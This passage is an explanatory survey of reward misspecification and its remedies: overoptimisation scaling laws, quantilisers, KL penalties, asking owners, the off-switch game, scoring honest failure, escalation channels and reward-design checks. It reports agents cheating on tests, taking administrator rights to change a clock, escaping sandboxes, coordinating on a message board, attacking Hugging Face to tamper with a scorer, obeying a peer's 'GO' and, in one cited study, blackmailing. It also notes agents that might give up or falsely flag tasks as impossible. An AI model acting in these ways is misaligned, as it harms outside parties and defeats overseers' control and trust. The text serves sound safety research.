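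To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the original one. This is the average, over the new policy's replies, of the logarithm of how much more probable the new policy makes each reply. It is 0 if nothing has changed. For best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, the gold scores followed these curves:

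- best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how soon further optimisation starts to reduce it. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-*n* gain peaks at *d* = 2.5, or about 1,400 replies, and falls to zero at *d* = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

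Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 performed little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

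Later work extended the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their model, the true rewards of possible replies are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the gain over the original policy is at most

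σ√(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

where *K* is the permitted divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The data limit arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* replies. The comparisons carry no information about any other reply, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant one it has evidence about. The best of *N* normally distributed rewards is at most about σ√(2 log *N*) above average. Raising this ceiling by 41% therefore requires squaring the number of relevant comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. Aouad and colleagues recommend that the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

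They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve in √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. The evidence for the exact shape is weaker, since a curve in log *M* explained 99.0%. The abstract reports fits of 97% to 99%, but the fits with noisy labels were about 95% to 96%. With those labels, log *M* did slightly better than √(log *M*) for the smallest proxy.

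The theorem gives a ceiling but does not explain why performance declines. The proxy in its construction is the best possible estimate given the comparisons, and optimising such an estimate harder never lowers the expected true reward. So the decline that Gao and colleagues measured must come from reward models that fall short of this ideal, for instance by extrapolating badly. Aouad and colleagues describe a related model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, in which an agent that optimises over a large space of outcomes is very likely to perform catastrophically.

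### Sudden failures as capability grows

The curves above bend smoothly, but the true reward can also fall suddenly, giving a designer little warning. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their networks but also by training them longer or giving them finer control or better observations. Greater capability lowered the true reward with five of the proxies, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden.

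In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The true objective included short journeys, but the proxy was the average speed of all vehicles. Small networks learned to merge the cars smoothly, while networks above a certain size learned to stop them altogether. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway no longer slowed down, and it left the passengers on the slip road stuck.

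Testing whether the proxy agrees with the true reward may not reveal that an agent is hacking the proxy. In most of the tasks, the two were positively correlated even for fully trained agents that were doing so.

Some of the five failures depend on the researchers' choice of true objective. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true objective was the total cost to a patient with little money. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units. A patient who cared more about health than cost might prefer the larger network, so this result is easier to dispute than the traffic result.

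### Sampling from trusted behaviour

One way to limit optimisation is to give the agent a target and let it accept any plan that reaches it. This fails if the first plan it finds is extreme. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues) gives the example of a system that must make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% probability. Making as many as physically possible also meets that target. In the server example, deleting all four groups satisfies "free at least 200 GB".

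Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser. It needs a trusted distribution over actions, such as a record of what competent people do. It ranks the actions by score and draws one at random from the top fraction *q* of the distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her main results.

A quantiliser limits harm that nobody has described. Let *C* be an unknown cost that is never negative. The quantiliser either drops an action or makes it 1/*q* times as likely as before, so

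expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ expected cost of the trusted distribution / *q*

Suppose the trusted record holds 1,000 past clean-ups, one of which destroyed something needed. If that counts as a harm of 1, the average harm in the record is 0.001, and the bound on expected harm is 0.001/*q*. With *q* = 0.1, the agent picks at random from the 100 clean-ups that freed the most space. If the harmful one is among them, the agent picks it with probability 0.01, which equals the bound. With *q* = 0.001, the agent always picks the top-scoring clean-up, and the bound is 1.

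The limit reduces performance somewhat. If scores are normally distributed, the top tenth averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, the top hundredth averages 2.67, and the best of 1,000 averages 3.24. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same cost guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

The bound applies to a single decision, so an agent that makes 100 such decisions could have an expected cost of 1. The problem is worse when harm comes from a combination of steps, because quantilising two steps separately at *q* = 0.1 can make a particular two-step plan 100 times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite mdps* adapts the method to whole policies in a Markov decision process. *When to use quantilization* explains that the guarantee assumes that whatever the score omits can only reduce an action's value. If administrators usually warn users before deleting, and the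 score ignores warnings, the top tenth of clean-ups may be those done without a warning. The bound helps only if omitting the warning is rare or nearly harmless.

### Penalising distance from a reference policy

Developers of language models more often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, so the system maximises

expected score − *c* × KL divergence from the reference policy

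This penalty compares the agent's behaviour with the reference, whereas a side-effect penalty compares states of the world. The best policy multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(score/*c*), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With *c* = 20 GB, if one plan scores 40 GB higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

If the errors are normally distributed under the reference policy, the penalty limits them well, because the argument that Aouad and colleagues use to bound the reward also bounds the error. The average overestimate for a policy with divergence *K* is at most √(2*K*) standard deviations, or 2.1 for *K* = 2.3.

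With heavy-tailed errors, the penalty may do almost nothing. Suppose the plan that triggers the counter fault has probability 0.001 under the reference policy and scores 1,000 GB more than any other. At *c* = 20, its weight is multiplied by e⁵⁰, and the agent chooses it practically every time. A strict budget for the divergence does better, but alone it allows far more risk than a quantiliser. All three limited methods below have a divergence of at most 2.3.

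| Method | Largest chance of choosing the faulty plan |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% |
| Quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 | 1% |
| Best of 26 draws | 2.6% |
| Any policy within the divergence budget | 43% |

Divergence is an average, so a policy can stay within a divergence limit while making one rare action common. A quantiliser and best-of-*n* sampling instead cap how much more likely any action can become, at 10 times and 26 times respectively here. Gao and colleagues also warn against comparing methods by divergence, because a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially and a large one can leave the reward unchanged.

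### Stopping early

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, varying the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, though they say this result may be sensitive to their training settings. Stopping early is simpler, but the designer has to measure the true objective occasionally to know when to stop. The similar peaks for the two policy sizes suggest that a designer could calibrate the stopping point on a small model. But a designer who extends a smooth trend to a larger model could miss a sudden failure like those Pan and colleagues found.

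Collecting new human comparisons during training can postpone the peak. If training covers a distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with a new reward model at each stage, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of β*d* log *k*. They derived this prediction by assuming that α and β stay constant across stages, and did not test it.

### Pessimism across several reward models

A designer can also train several reward models and use the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. This resembles planning for the worst of several possible true rewards, except that the candidates are separately trained models. Combining the scores this way largely removes errors that are independent across models. If each of three models wrongly gives a huge score to one plan in 1,000, all three do so for only one plan in a billion.

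An ensemble does not correct errors that all its models share. Models trained on the same comparisons may all have learned that longer replies are better, and if nobody recorded which files have backups, none of the models scoring the server's plans would penalise deleting the only copy of a file. Aouad and colleagues cite several papers in which ensembles or pessimism reduced overoptimisation. In one of these, by Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking, according to the title. Aouad and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Zhu and colleagues, in which a pessimistic estimate succeeds where the ordinary estimate can fail, provided that the data cover the relevant behaviour. But pessimism also makes the agent avoid good plans on which the models happen to disagree.

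### Setting the limit from measured reliability

A designer still has to choose *q*, and one proposal is to derive it from a measured bound on the proxy's error. Suppose the average size of the error under the trusted distribution is at most ε. If the error is treated as the unknown cost, the quantiliser overestimates the true value by at most ε/*q* on average. The average true value is therefore at least the average proxy score of the top fraction *q* minus ε/*q*, and the designer picks the *q* that maximises this lower bound.

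Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 GB and ε is 1 GB. The table shows the guaranteed gain over the average score.

| *q* | Average score gain | Largest average overestimate | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 28 GB | 5 GB | 23 GB |
| 0.1 | 35 GB | 10 GB | 25 GB |
| 0.05 | 41 GB | 20 GB | 21 GB |
| 0.01 | 53 GB | 100 GB | −47 GB |

The best choice is about 0.1. If the proxy were ten times as accurate, the best choice would be about 0.015, with a guarantee of 44 GB, so a more accurate proxy allows the agent more freedom. A version of the proposal that tracks each plan's uncertainty separately can also exclude the highest-scoring plans when their estimates are too uncertain.

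The bound depends on measuring the average error accurately. The designer can compare scores with true values on a fresh sample from the trusted distribution and add a margin for sampling error. This works if the errors have a known maximum. But a 1,000 GB error in one plan out of 1,000 gives an average error of 1 GB, and a sample of 100 plans would miss it about 90% of the time. If the other scores were exact, the designer would then measure an error of zero and choose a far smaller *q* than is safe.

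### Where the trusted distribution comes from

Guarantees for quantilisers are relative to the trusted distribution, which may include harmful actions. An administrator who deletes groups A and B at every clean-up destroys something needed in 5.95% of them. At *q* = 0.1, the bound for a quantiliser that imitates her is 59.5%, which is too high to offer much protection. The record can also go out of date. Once lawyers have ordered staff to preserve the logs, repeating nearly any clean-up in the record would break the order.

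For some tasks no suitable distribution exists. Taylor and colleagues regard this as the main problem with quantilisers, because the distribution has to be safe to sample from at random and its top 1% has to be likely to solve the task. If only one trusted plan in a million would solve the task, *q* has to be about 0.000001, so an expected cost of 0.001 under the trusted distribution gives a bound of 1,000 on the agent's expected cost. The guarantee is therefore strongest for tasks that people already do fairly well, where the agent has the least room to improve on them.

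A designer could use a language model's output as the trusted distribution, since the model will propose plans for almost any task. But its plans may be harmful more often than a careful expert's, and the designer has to estimate how often for the bound to be informative.

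## Saying what the system should do when it cannot comply

An agent that optimises gently still looks for a plan to carry out, and sometimes no acceptable plan exists. The server agent, for example, cannot free 200 GB while keeping the risk of harm under 5%. If the specification omits this case, the agent must choose which requirement to break. The designer can instead allow it to stop short of the target, ask somebody, or report that the task is faulty. The specification must then state when the agent may do each of these, who receives the question or report, and how the grader scores each response.

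### What a question is worth

Suppose the agent can ask the owners of a group whether they need it, and the owners always answer correctly. Each question carries a penalty of 15 GB for the delay and the owners' time. There is a 70% chance that nobody needs the experiment results in group C, in which case the agent deletes them and gains 150 GB. Otherwise it leaves them alone. The expected value of asking is 0.7 × 150 − 15 = 90 GB. The same calculation works for the other groups.

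| Group | Delete without asking | Ask first | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, build files | 114 | 103.8 | 0 |
| B, old logs | 50 | 61 | 0 |
| C, experiment results | −30 | 90 | 0 |
| D, personal archives | −310 | 5 | 0 |

A question is worth asking only if the answer is likely enough to change what the agent does. Asking about the build files would improve the result by 4.8 GB on average, which is less than the 15 GB penalty for asking. For group C, asking is the best choice when the chance that somebody needs the results is between 3.3% and 90%.

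The designer can also answer questions before the system goes into use, as in active inverse reward design, and those answers shape the reward for every later case. A question asked during use settles one case, but it can concern files that did not exist when the designer wrote the specification.

But owners make mistakes. If they give the wrong answer with probability *e*, asking about group C is worth 90 − 240*e*, so the agent should leave the results alone once *e* exceeds 37.5%. Asking about the logs is worth 61 − 102*e*. Once *e* exceeds about 11%, this falls below 50 and the best choice is to delete the logs without asking. An agent that thinks its users are careless may therefore consult them less and take more risk.

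### Why a machine might accept being switched off

An assistance game models a person and a machine sharing a reward that only the person knows. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small assistance game, the off-switch game, to study whether a machine would let a person turn it off. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

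Let *U* be the action's value to the person, which the machine does not know. Acting at once is worth E[*U*] and switching off is worth 0. A person who knows *U* allows the action only when *U* is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], and

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Waiting is never worse than the other two options. For group C, waiting is worth 105, compared with −30 for acting and 0 for switching off. The 105 is the value of the question above without its cost. The machine accepts the off switch because the person's decision to use it is evidence that the action is bad, so it needs no separate reward for obedience.

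The argument assumes the machine is trying to maximise the person's reward. An agent that earns points only for gigabytes freed would lower its expected score by waiting whenever the owner might refuse.

It also assumes that the machine is uncertain about the right things. If the machine is sure that *U* is positive, waiting gains nothing, and even a tiny penalty for waiting makes it better to act at once. In the inverse reward design example, an agent that wrongly believed the designer had tested on servers with experiment results would put the chance that somebody needs group C at about 0.6% instead of 30%. It would then value deletion at 146 and asking at 134, so it would not ask.

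The person must also understand the proposal. An owner who approves deleting "old data" without realising that this includes the thesis results has not given the agent the information the argument relies on.

A designer who doubts any of these assumptions can require the agent to ask, and enforce the rule with a shield. If the agent asks about every group, the total value in the table is 259.8, compared with 270 for the best mixture of asking and deleting. On this server, the designer therefore loses only about 10 GB by using a rule that does not depend on the agent's own confidence. On a server with 10,000 folders, the loss would be much larger, and owners who receive that many questions may start approving everything. If the owner always says yes, asking about group C is worth −45.

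### Contracts with gaps

Even a person who knows what they want cannot write instructions for every situation. In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared reward functions to incomplete contracts. The parties to a contract cannot foresee every circumstance, and some of what they care about is too hard to describe or too hard for a court to verify. Contracts work anyway because people use law, custom and shared expectations to fill in the terms that nobody wrote down.

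A contractor clearing a server might find a letter from lawyers ordering staff to preserve its logs. The contract doesn't cover this, but most contractors would stop and call someone. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that a machine given only a reward function lacks the background understanding to do the same, and that alignment therefore depends on building systems that can fill gaps in their objectives as people fill gaps in contracts.

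The designer of a specification should therefore decide in advance who settles the cases it does not cover. The server agent's instructions could state that the owner decides about any kind of file not listed, and that if the owner does not reply within a week, the file stays and the agent reports how far short of the target it fell. This rule is much shorter than a list of exceptions, and it would have protected the logs without mentioning lawyers, provided the agent recognised that its instructions did not cover the situation.

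The comparison with contracts has a limit. A contractor who ignores the letter may lose the client or face a lawsuit, which helps enforce unwritten terms. An AI agent faces no such consequences unless somebody builds them into training or gives another program the power to stop the agent.

### Recognising when to ask

Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, reaches a similar conclusion from machine learning. He argues that agents in general settings will inevitably meet situations unlike those in their training, and that no reward function written or learned beforehand can be correct for all of them. An agent therefore has to detect unfamiliar situations and act cautiously in them, for example by asking for help. He notes that researchers have studied this kind of detection much more for tasks such as image classification than for agents.

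*When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) tested one way of deciding when to ask. Its agent crosses a grid representing a frozen lake and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal without falling into a hole. At each step, the program runs the agent's neural network 100 times, each time switching off a random fifth of its units, and compares the resulting action probabilities to estimate uncertainty. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the program asks a language model to choose the action instead.

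The measure of uncertainty is the sum of two quantities. One is high when the runs give different probabilities, which suggests that the agent lacks experience. The other is high when each run gives the actions similar probabilities, which may mean only that two moves are equally good. If half the runs put the probability of moving left at 90% and the other half put it at 10%, the total is 0.69, the maximum for two actions. The total is the same if every run puts the probability at 50%. The program therefore requests help in both cases, although only the first is a sign of unfamiliarity. Monteiro and colleagues intend this, because the language model's general knowledge may help to break a tie.

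On new maps of the same size as those used in training, asking a language model brought no consistent improvement. On the 8 × 8 grid, the agent alone earned an average of 0.79, and one with a language model of 3 billion parameters earned 0.71. Asking helped in transfer tasks, where the combination earned 0.95. The language models could not solve the task alone and earned close to nothing on the test maps.

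The best threshold depended on the adviser. Models of 3 to 14 billion parameters needed a threshold above 0.9 to keep out their unreliable advice. For the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, the best threshold on 7 × 7 maps was 0.12, so the agent consulted it at nearly every step. In the server example, too, when to ask the owners depends on how good their answers are. But a language model can be consulted often with little inconvenience, and the experiment did not test how often a person would tolerate such questions.

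If no input to the network records whether a backup exists, all 100 runs may predict that deleting the logs is safe, and nothing would prompt the agent to ask.

### What honest failure earns

The training score also has to reward the agent for stopping or asking. Suppose the agent cannot solve a task, and the grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else, including an honest admission of failure and a detected attempt to cheat. If cheating goes undetected with probability *s*, its expected score is *s*. Admitting failure scores 0, so cheating has a higher expected score whenever *s* is above zero.

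With a penalty of 4 for detected cheating, cheating is worth *s* − 4(1 − *s*), or 5*s* − 4, so it pays only if *s* is above 80%. The designer can also give credit for honest failure. With a penalty *P* and a credit *h*, cheating pays only if

*s* > (*P* + *h*) / (1 + *P*)

| Credit for honest failure | Cheating pays with no penalty | Cheating pays with a penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At any chance of success | Above 80% |
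| 0.3 | Above 30% | Above 86% |
| 0.8 | Above 80% | Above 96% |

A credit of 0.8 deters cheating on impossible tasks as well as a penalty of 4 does, and it does not risk punishing an honest agent by mistake. But it also makes giving up more attractive on tasks that the agent could solve. Suppose a serious attempt reduces the reward by 0.05, perhaps through the discount factor, and an agent that tries and fails can still admit it and receive the credit *h*. Trying is then worth *q* + (1 − *q*)*h* − 0.05, where *q* is the chance of success, so the agent tries only if *q*(1 − *h*) is above 0.05. The chance of success at which trying becomes worthwhile is 5% with no credit and 25% with a credit of 0.8. Training can make this worse, because an agent that stops attempting hard tasks never has the successes it would learn from.

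One remedy is to reward an agent for reporting a broken task only when the report is correct. The designer then has to know which tasks are broken. Planting some broken tasks would provide known cases, though the agent might learn to recognise the planted ones.

A penalty on its own can leave cheating as the best action when a task is faulty. Suppose the grader subtracts 0.6 from any solution that passes by cheating. On a sound task, an honest solution earns 1 and cheating earns 0.4, so the agent learns to be honest. If a faulty test rejects every correct solution, an honest solution and a report of the fault both earn 0, while cheating still earns 0.4. Cheating then remains the best action unless the penalty exceeds the reward for passing or the report earns more than 0.4.

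Strong penalties can work well where honest solutions exist. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on programming problems and penalised it when a monitor of its internal states detected signs of cheating. Cheating fell from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%, and the model still produced honest, correct solutions.

The monitor's training labels also mattered. Jiang and colleagues labelled every attempted shortcut as cheating, whether or not it worked. On problems where the model could edit the tests, monitors trained only on successful cheating ranked an attempt above an honest solution to the same problem between 13% and 65% of the time, where 50% is chance. Monitors trained on all attempts did so at least 96% of the time. A penalty based on the first kind of monitor would leave many failed attempts unpunished, so the model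 would often lose nothing by trying to cheat. However, the drop in cheating was measured as a share of passing solutions, so it does not show what the model does when no honest solution can pass.

### The Hugging Face incident

A case from July 2026 involved both impossible tasks and agents that were mistaken about their grader. OpenAI ran several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a hacking test in which an agent must exploit an intended weakness in a piece of software to obtain a secret string called a flag. The test machines were meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around both restrictions, shared information on an improvised message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Redwood Research, an AI safety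 organisation that investigated with the evaluation group METR, counted about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 that took part in the attack.

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible, though an unsolved task may just be very hard. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that agents rarely gave up, and that those allowed to reason for longer were more likely to end up on the board. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) notes that recent evidence suggests models cheat more severely when they are stuck.

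*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) argues that impossible tasks explain why agents came to the board but not why they then attacked Hugging Face, since the flag was already available by then. Most of the agents had obtained the correct flag by cheating, in many cases days earlier, but believed it would not be enough. The 2026 paper points out that this belief had a real source, because some agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym, in which a language model runs a second check on whether the agent used the intended weakness.

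The agents' reasoning supports this. Redwood Research found that their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. The finding is limited because, according to METR (2026), the data omitted some of the activity and the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how an agent had obtained the flag, so the attack could not raise any score, but the agents were responding to the grader they had read about. Suppose a pass scored 1, and an agent thought that a stolen flag had a 10% chance of passing, or 60% if it knew the scorer's code. With no penalty for detection, breaking in to get the code would seem to raise its expected score by 0.5. With a penalty of 4, its expected score would be −1 even with the code, and it would do better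 to admit failure.

Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two coauthors examined the scoring, according to Financiarul (2026), a Romanian outlet summarising a Fortune report. They found that an agent unable to solve a task received the same failing mark whether it admitted this or the grader caught it cheating. Knox thinks this was probably one of the causes. The newsletter EHO Musings suggests that a sensible person would instead have reported that the supplied means could not produce the required result.

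The scoring of one evaluation cannot be the whole cause, because an evaluation normally measures a model without changing its weights. The tendency to look for another way in must have come earlier, and OpenAI found examples in training. In one, the instructions required a post on a simulated social media site to show a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent took administrator rights on its machine, changed the time and received a positive reward. OpenAI says that at the scale of its training it is difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. Rewarding success on a task like this teaches the agent to get around obstacles.

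Some agents refused to take part, reasoning that the activity was clearly unethical. Another recognised that its task did not authorise it to attack an outside company, and paused. A peer then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated the message as authorisation and continued. An instruction to ask when in doubt would not have been enough, because the agent accepted an answer from a peer with no authority to give one.

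OpenAI calls one cause of the incident "difficult tasks without a safe exit". It says that when a task is broken or impossible, an agent should ask for clarification or stop safely. It also says it is expanding its use of graders that reward agents for doing so and for correctly identifying broken tasks. These graders assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. According to the company, designers sometimes want the agent to take a shortcut, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones in training. Its account of the incident includes no results for the new graders.

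Changes made without retraining also had a large effect. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave the models the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' versions use. The models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym then fell, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100. The instructions encourage models to stay within bounds, but OpenAI changed the instructions and software together, so the effect of the wording alone is unknown.

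### Giving the agent somewhere to report a fault

An escalation channel is a tool that lets an agent report a problem to somebody independent of the task instead of working around it. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested one on nine programming problems whose faulty checkers rejected valid solutions or used incorrect test data. Correct solutions existed, but they did not always pass.

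In each condition, each of the eight models attempted every problem five times, for 360 runs. An agent counted as cheating if it hardcoded answers or changed the test files. Some agents received the reporting tool, some received a policy document that explicitly prohibited both forms of cheating, and some received both.

| Condition | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| One sentence against cheating in the prompt | 16.9% |
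| Reporting tool only | 15.0% |
| Policy document only | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

The tool and the policy seem to work largely independently. The tool alone cut the odds of cheating by a factor of 2.1 and the policy alone by 4.1, which would multiply to 8.8 if neither affected the other. The measured factor for both together was 9.2. Of the reports agents filed, 98.7% came from runs without cheating. The reports identified the real fault 99.4% of the time, compared with 85.8% for concerns that a monitor picked up from the agent's visible reasoning.

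The channel did not appear to encourage agents to give up. They solved 50.6% of problems with neither measure and 52.5% with both, a difference well within chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview filed a report in more than half of its runs with both measures, but its solution rate did not change significantly. Its runs with a report were also longer than those without.

The results varied by model. With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely, and the two Gemini models accounted for all 19 remaining cases. With only the tool or only the policy, Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more often than with neither. Gomez had dropped six other models because they rarely cheated to begin with, so the reduction applies to models already prone to cheating. Most of the remaining cases involved changing the test files, which the tool and the policy reduced less than they reduced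 hardcoding.

The nine problems are a small sample. Without either measure, the rate of cheating ranged from 2.5% to 77.5% across the problems, and Gomez describes the evidence that the result generalises to other faulty tasks as suggestive. Her earlier study tested a channel of this kind in a very different situation, where models had an opportunity to blackmail somebody. Harmful actions fell from 38.7% to 1.2% across ten models.

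Gomez did not offer the channel on problems with sound checkers, so the experiment does not show how often agents would raise false alarms. The experiment also attached no reward to reports. A designer who rewards them in training brings back the trade-off between honesty and effort, and an agent may learn to report faults in any task that looks difficult. In the server example, the agent might report that the 200 GB target is impossible because nobody has confirmed that the build files are safe to delete, even though deleting them without asking is the best choice in the table.

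## Checking a specification before training on it

The agents in Gomez's experiment could report a fault, but reporting helps only once an agent is already working on a faulty task. A designer can find many faults earlier by examining the specification before training. It makes sense to start with the checks that need only pencil and paper.

### Eight checks for a reward

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists eight checks for a reward function. Brad Knox, the lead author, later examined the scoring behind the Hugging Face incident.

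| Check | What to look for | On the server |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Rewards for a way of working instead of an outcome | A bonus for deleting files over a year old |
| Preference order | A worse outcome that scores higher than a better one | Deleting everything scores highest if only gigabytes count |
| Risk tolerance | A gamble that pays under the reward but that people would refuse | A 10% chance of destroying a needed group for 60 GB |
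| Learnable loopholes | Unwanted behaviour that earns reward | Moving the logs onto a colleague's disk |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters but has no term in the reward | Whether a backup exists |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same outcome | Separate penalties for lost files and for complaints about them |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights tuned until a trained agent looks right | Adjusting the penalty until one test server looks right |
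| Incomplete description | An unstated discount factor, time limit or stopping condition | The discount factor, which determines whether the agent asks |

A reward that fails any of the top four checks has a fault. Failing one of the others is a warning to look further.

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications on self-driving cars trained by reinforcement learning, and studied ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and stopping conditions, so they asked the researchers for the missing details. All eight teams that explained how they designed their reward had adjusted it until the trained car drove acceptably.

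At least 13 of the 19 publications used reward shaping, which means rewarding behaviour that usually leads to a good outcome. One reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. On the server, a designer might add a bonus of one point per gigabyte for deleting files older than a year. If group C's experiment results are more than a year old, deleting them is worth 300 − 180 = 120 instead of −30, so the agent deletes them.

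The best-known safe form of shaping assigns a potential Φ to every state and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′. Over a whole run these additions cancel, apart from a term that depends only on the starting state, so the best policies stay the same.

To check the preference order, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison, and seven of those gave the crash a higher score, though one of the seven was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The reward published with the driving simulator CARLA, for example, gives one point for each metre of progress. Knox and colleagues estimate that a car that crashes halfway along a 1 km route scores 501 and a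 parked car scores 0.

### Indifference points

A reward can score the parked car above the crash and still favour driving with far too many crashes. To find out how many, the designer compares doing nothing with a gamble that succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise fails. The indifference point is the value of *p* at which both have the same expected score:

*G*(nothing) = *p* × *G*(success) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(failure)

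Here *G* is the total reward for a run. If the real chance of success is above the indifference point, an agent that maximises the reward will gamble.

One of the two rewards that passed the crash comparison was for crossing a road junction. It gave −0.01 for every 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and that the time limit is 20 seconds, or 100 steps. The three scores are then:

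- crossing safely: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8;
- colliding halfway: −10 − 0.1 = −10.1;
- waiting until time runs out: −1.

The indifference point is a success rate of (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1), or about 0.835, so the car scores more by driving than by waiting even if it crashes in 16% of its attempts. At the indifference point, it makes about five safe crossings for every collision. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car has one collision every 0.11 km. None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17.

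The accepted risk also depends on numbers that seem unrelated to safety, such as the time limit. The same driving study used a 60-second limit at junctions where the car's view was blocked. Waiting until the limit would score −3, so if crossing still took 4 seconds, it would score higher than waiting even with a 34% chance of a crash.

A designer might keep the collision penalty low on purpose, because an unskilled agent facing a high penalty may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest fixing the true penalty at a level that people would accept, starting training with a smaller one, and raising it as the driving improves.

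On the server, doing nothing scores 0. Deleting a group of *g* gigabytes scores *g* if nobody needs it and *g* − 600 if somebody does, so deleting breaks even when the chance that somebody needs the group is *g*/600. A penalty of 600 therefore means accepting up to a 10% chance of destroying a needed group to free 60 GB. An owner can judge that trade much more easily than whether 600 is the right penalty.

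Her answer can be approximate. Deleting A and B is the best plan at any penalty between 500 and 1,600, which corresponds to any answer between 12% and 3.75% for the largest chance she would accept for 60 GB.

The trade-off should also be acceptable at other sizes, since a fixed penalty allows more risk for larger groups. If an owner would refuse to destroy a group that somebody certainly needs, however much space it freed, no fixed penalty represents her view, and a cap on the probability of harm would express it better.

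### Ranking sample behaviours by hand

The designer can extend this comparison to a larger set of behaviours. The owner ranks several plans, including some bad ones, without seeing their scores, and the designer compares her ranking with the specification's. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) points out that people often cannot state everything they want until a counterexample shows them what they left out, so ranking plans may also bring out requirements that nobody had written down.

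*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of this agreement called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), writes it as

(*P* − *Q*) / √((*P* + *Q* + *X*)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*))

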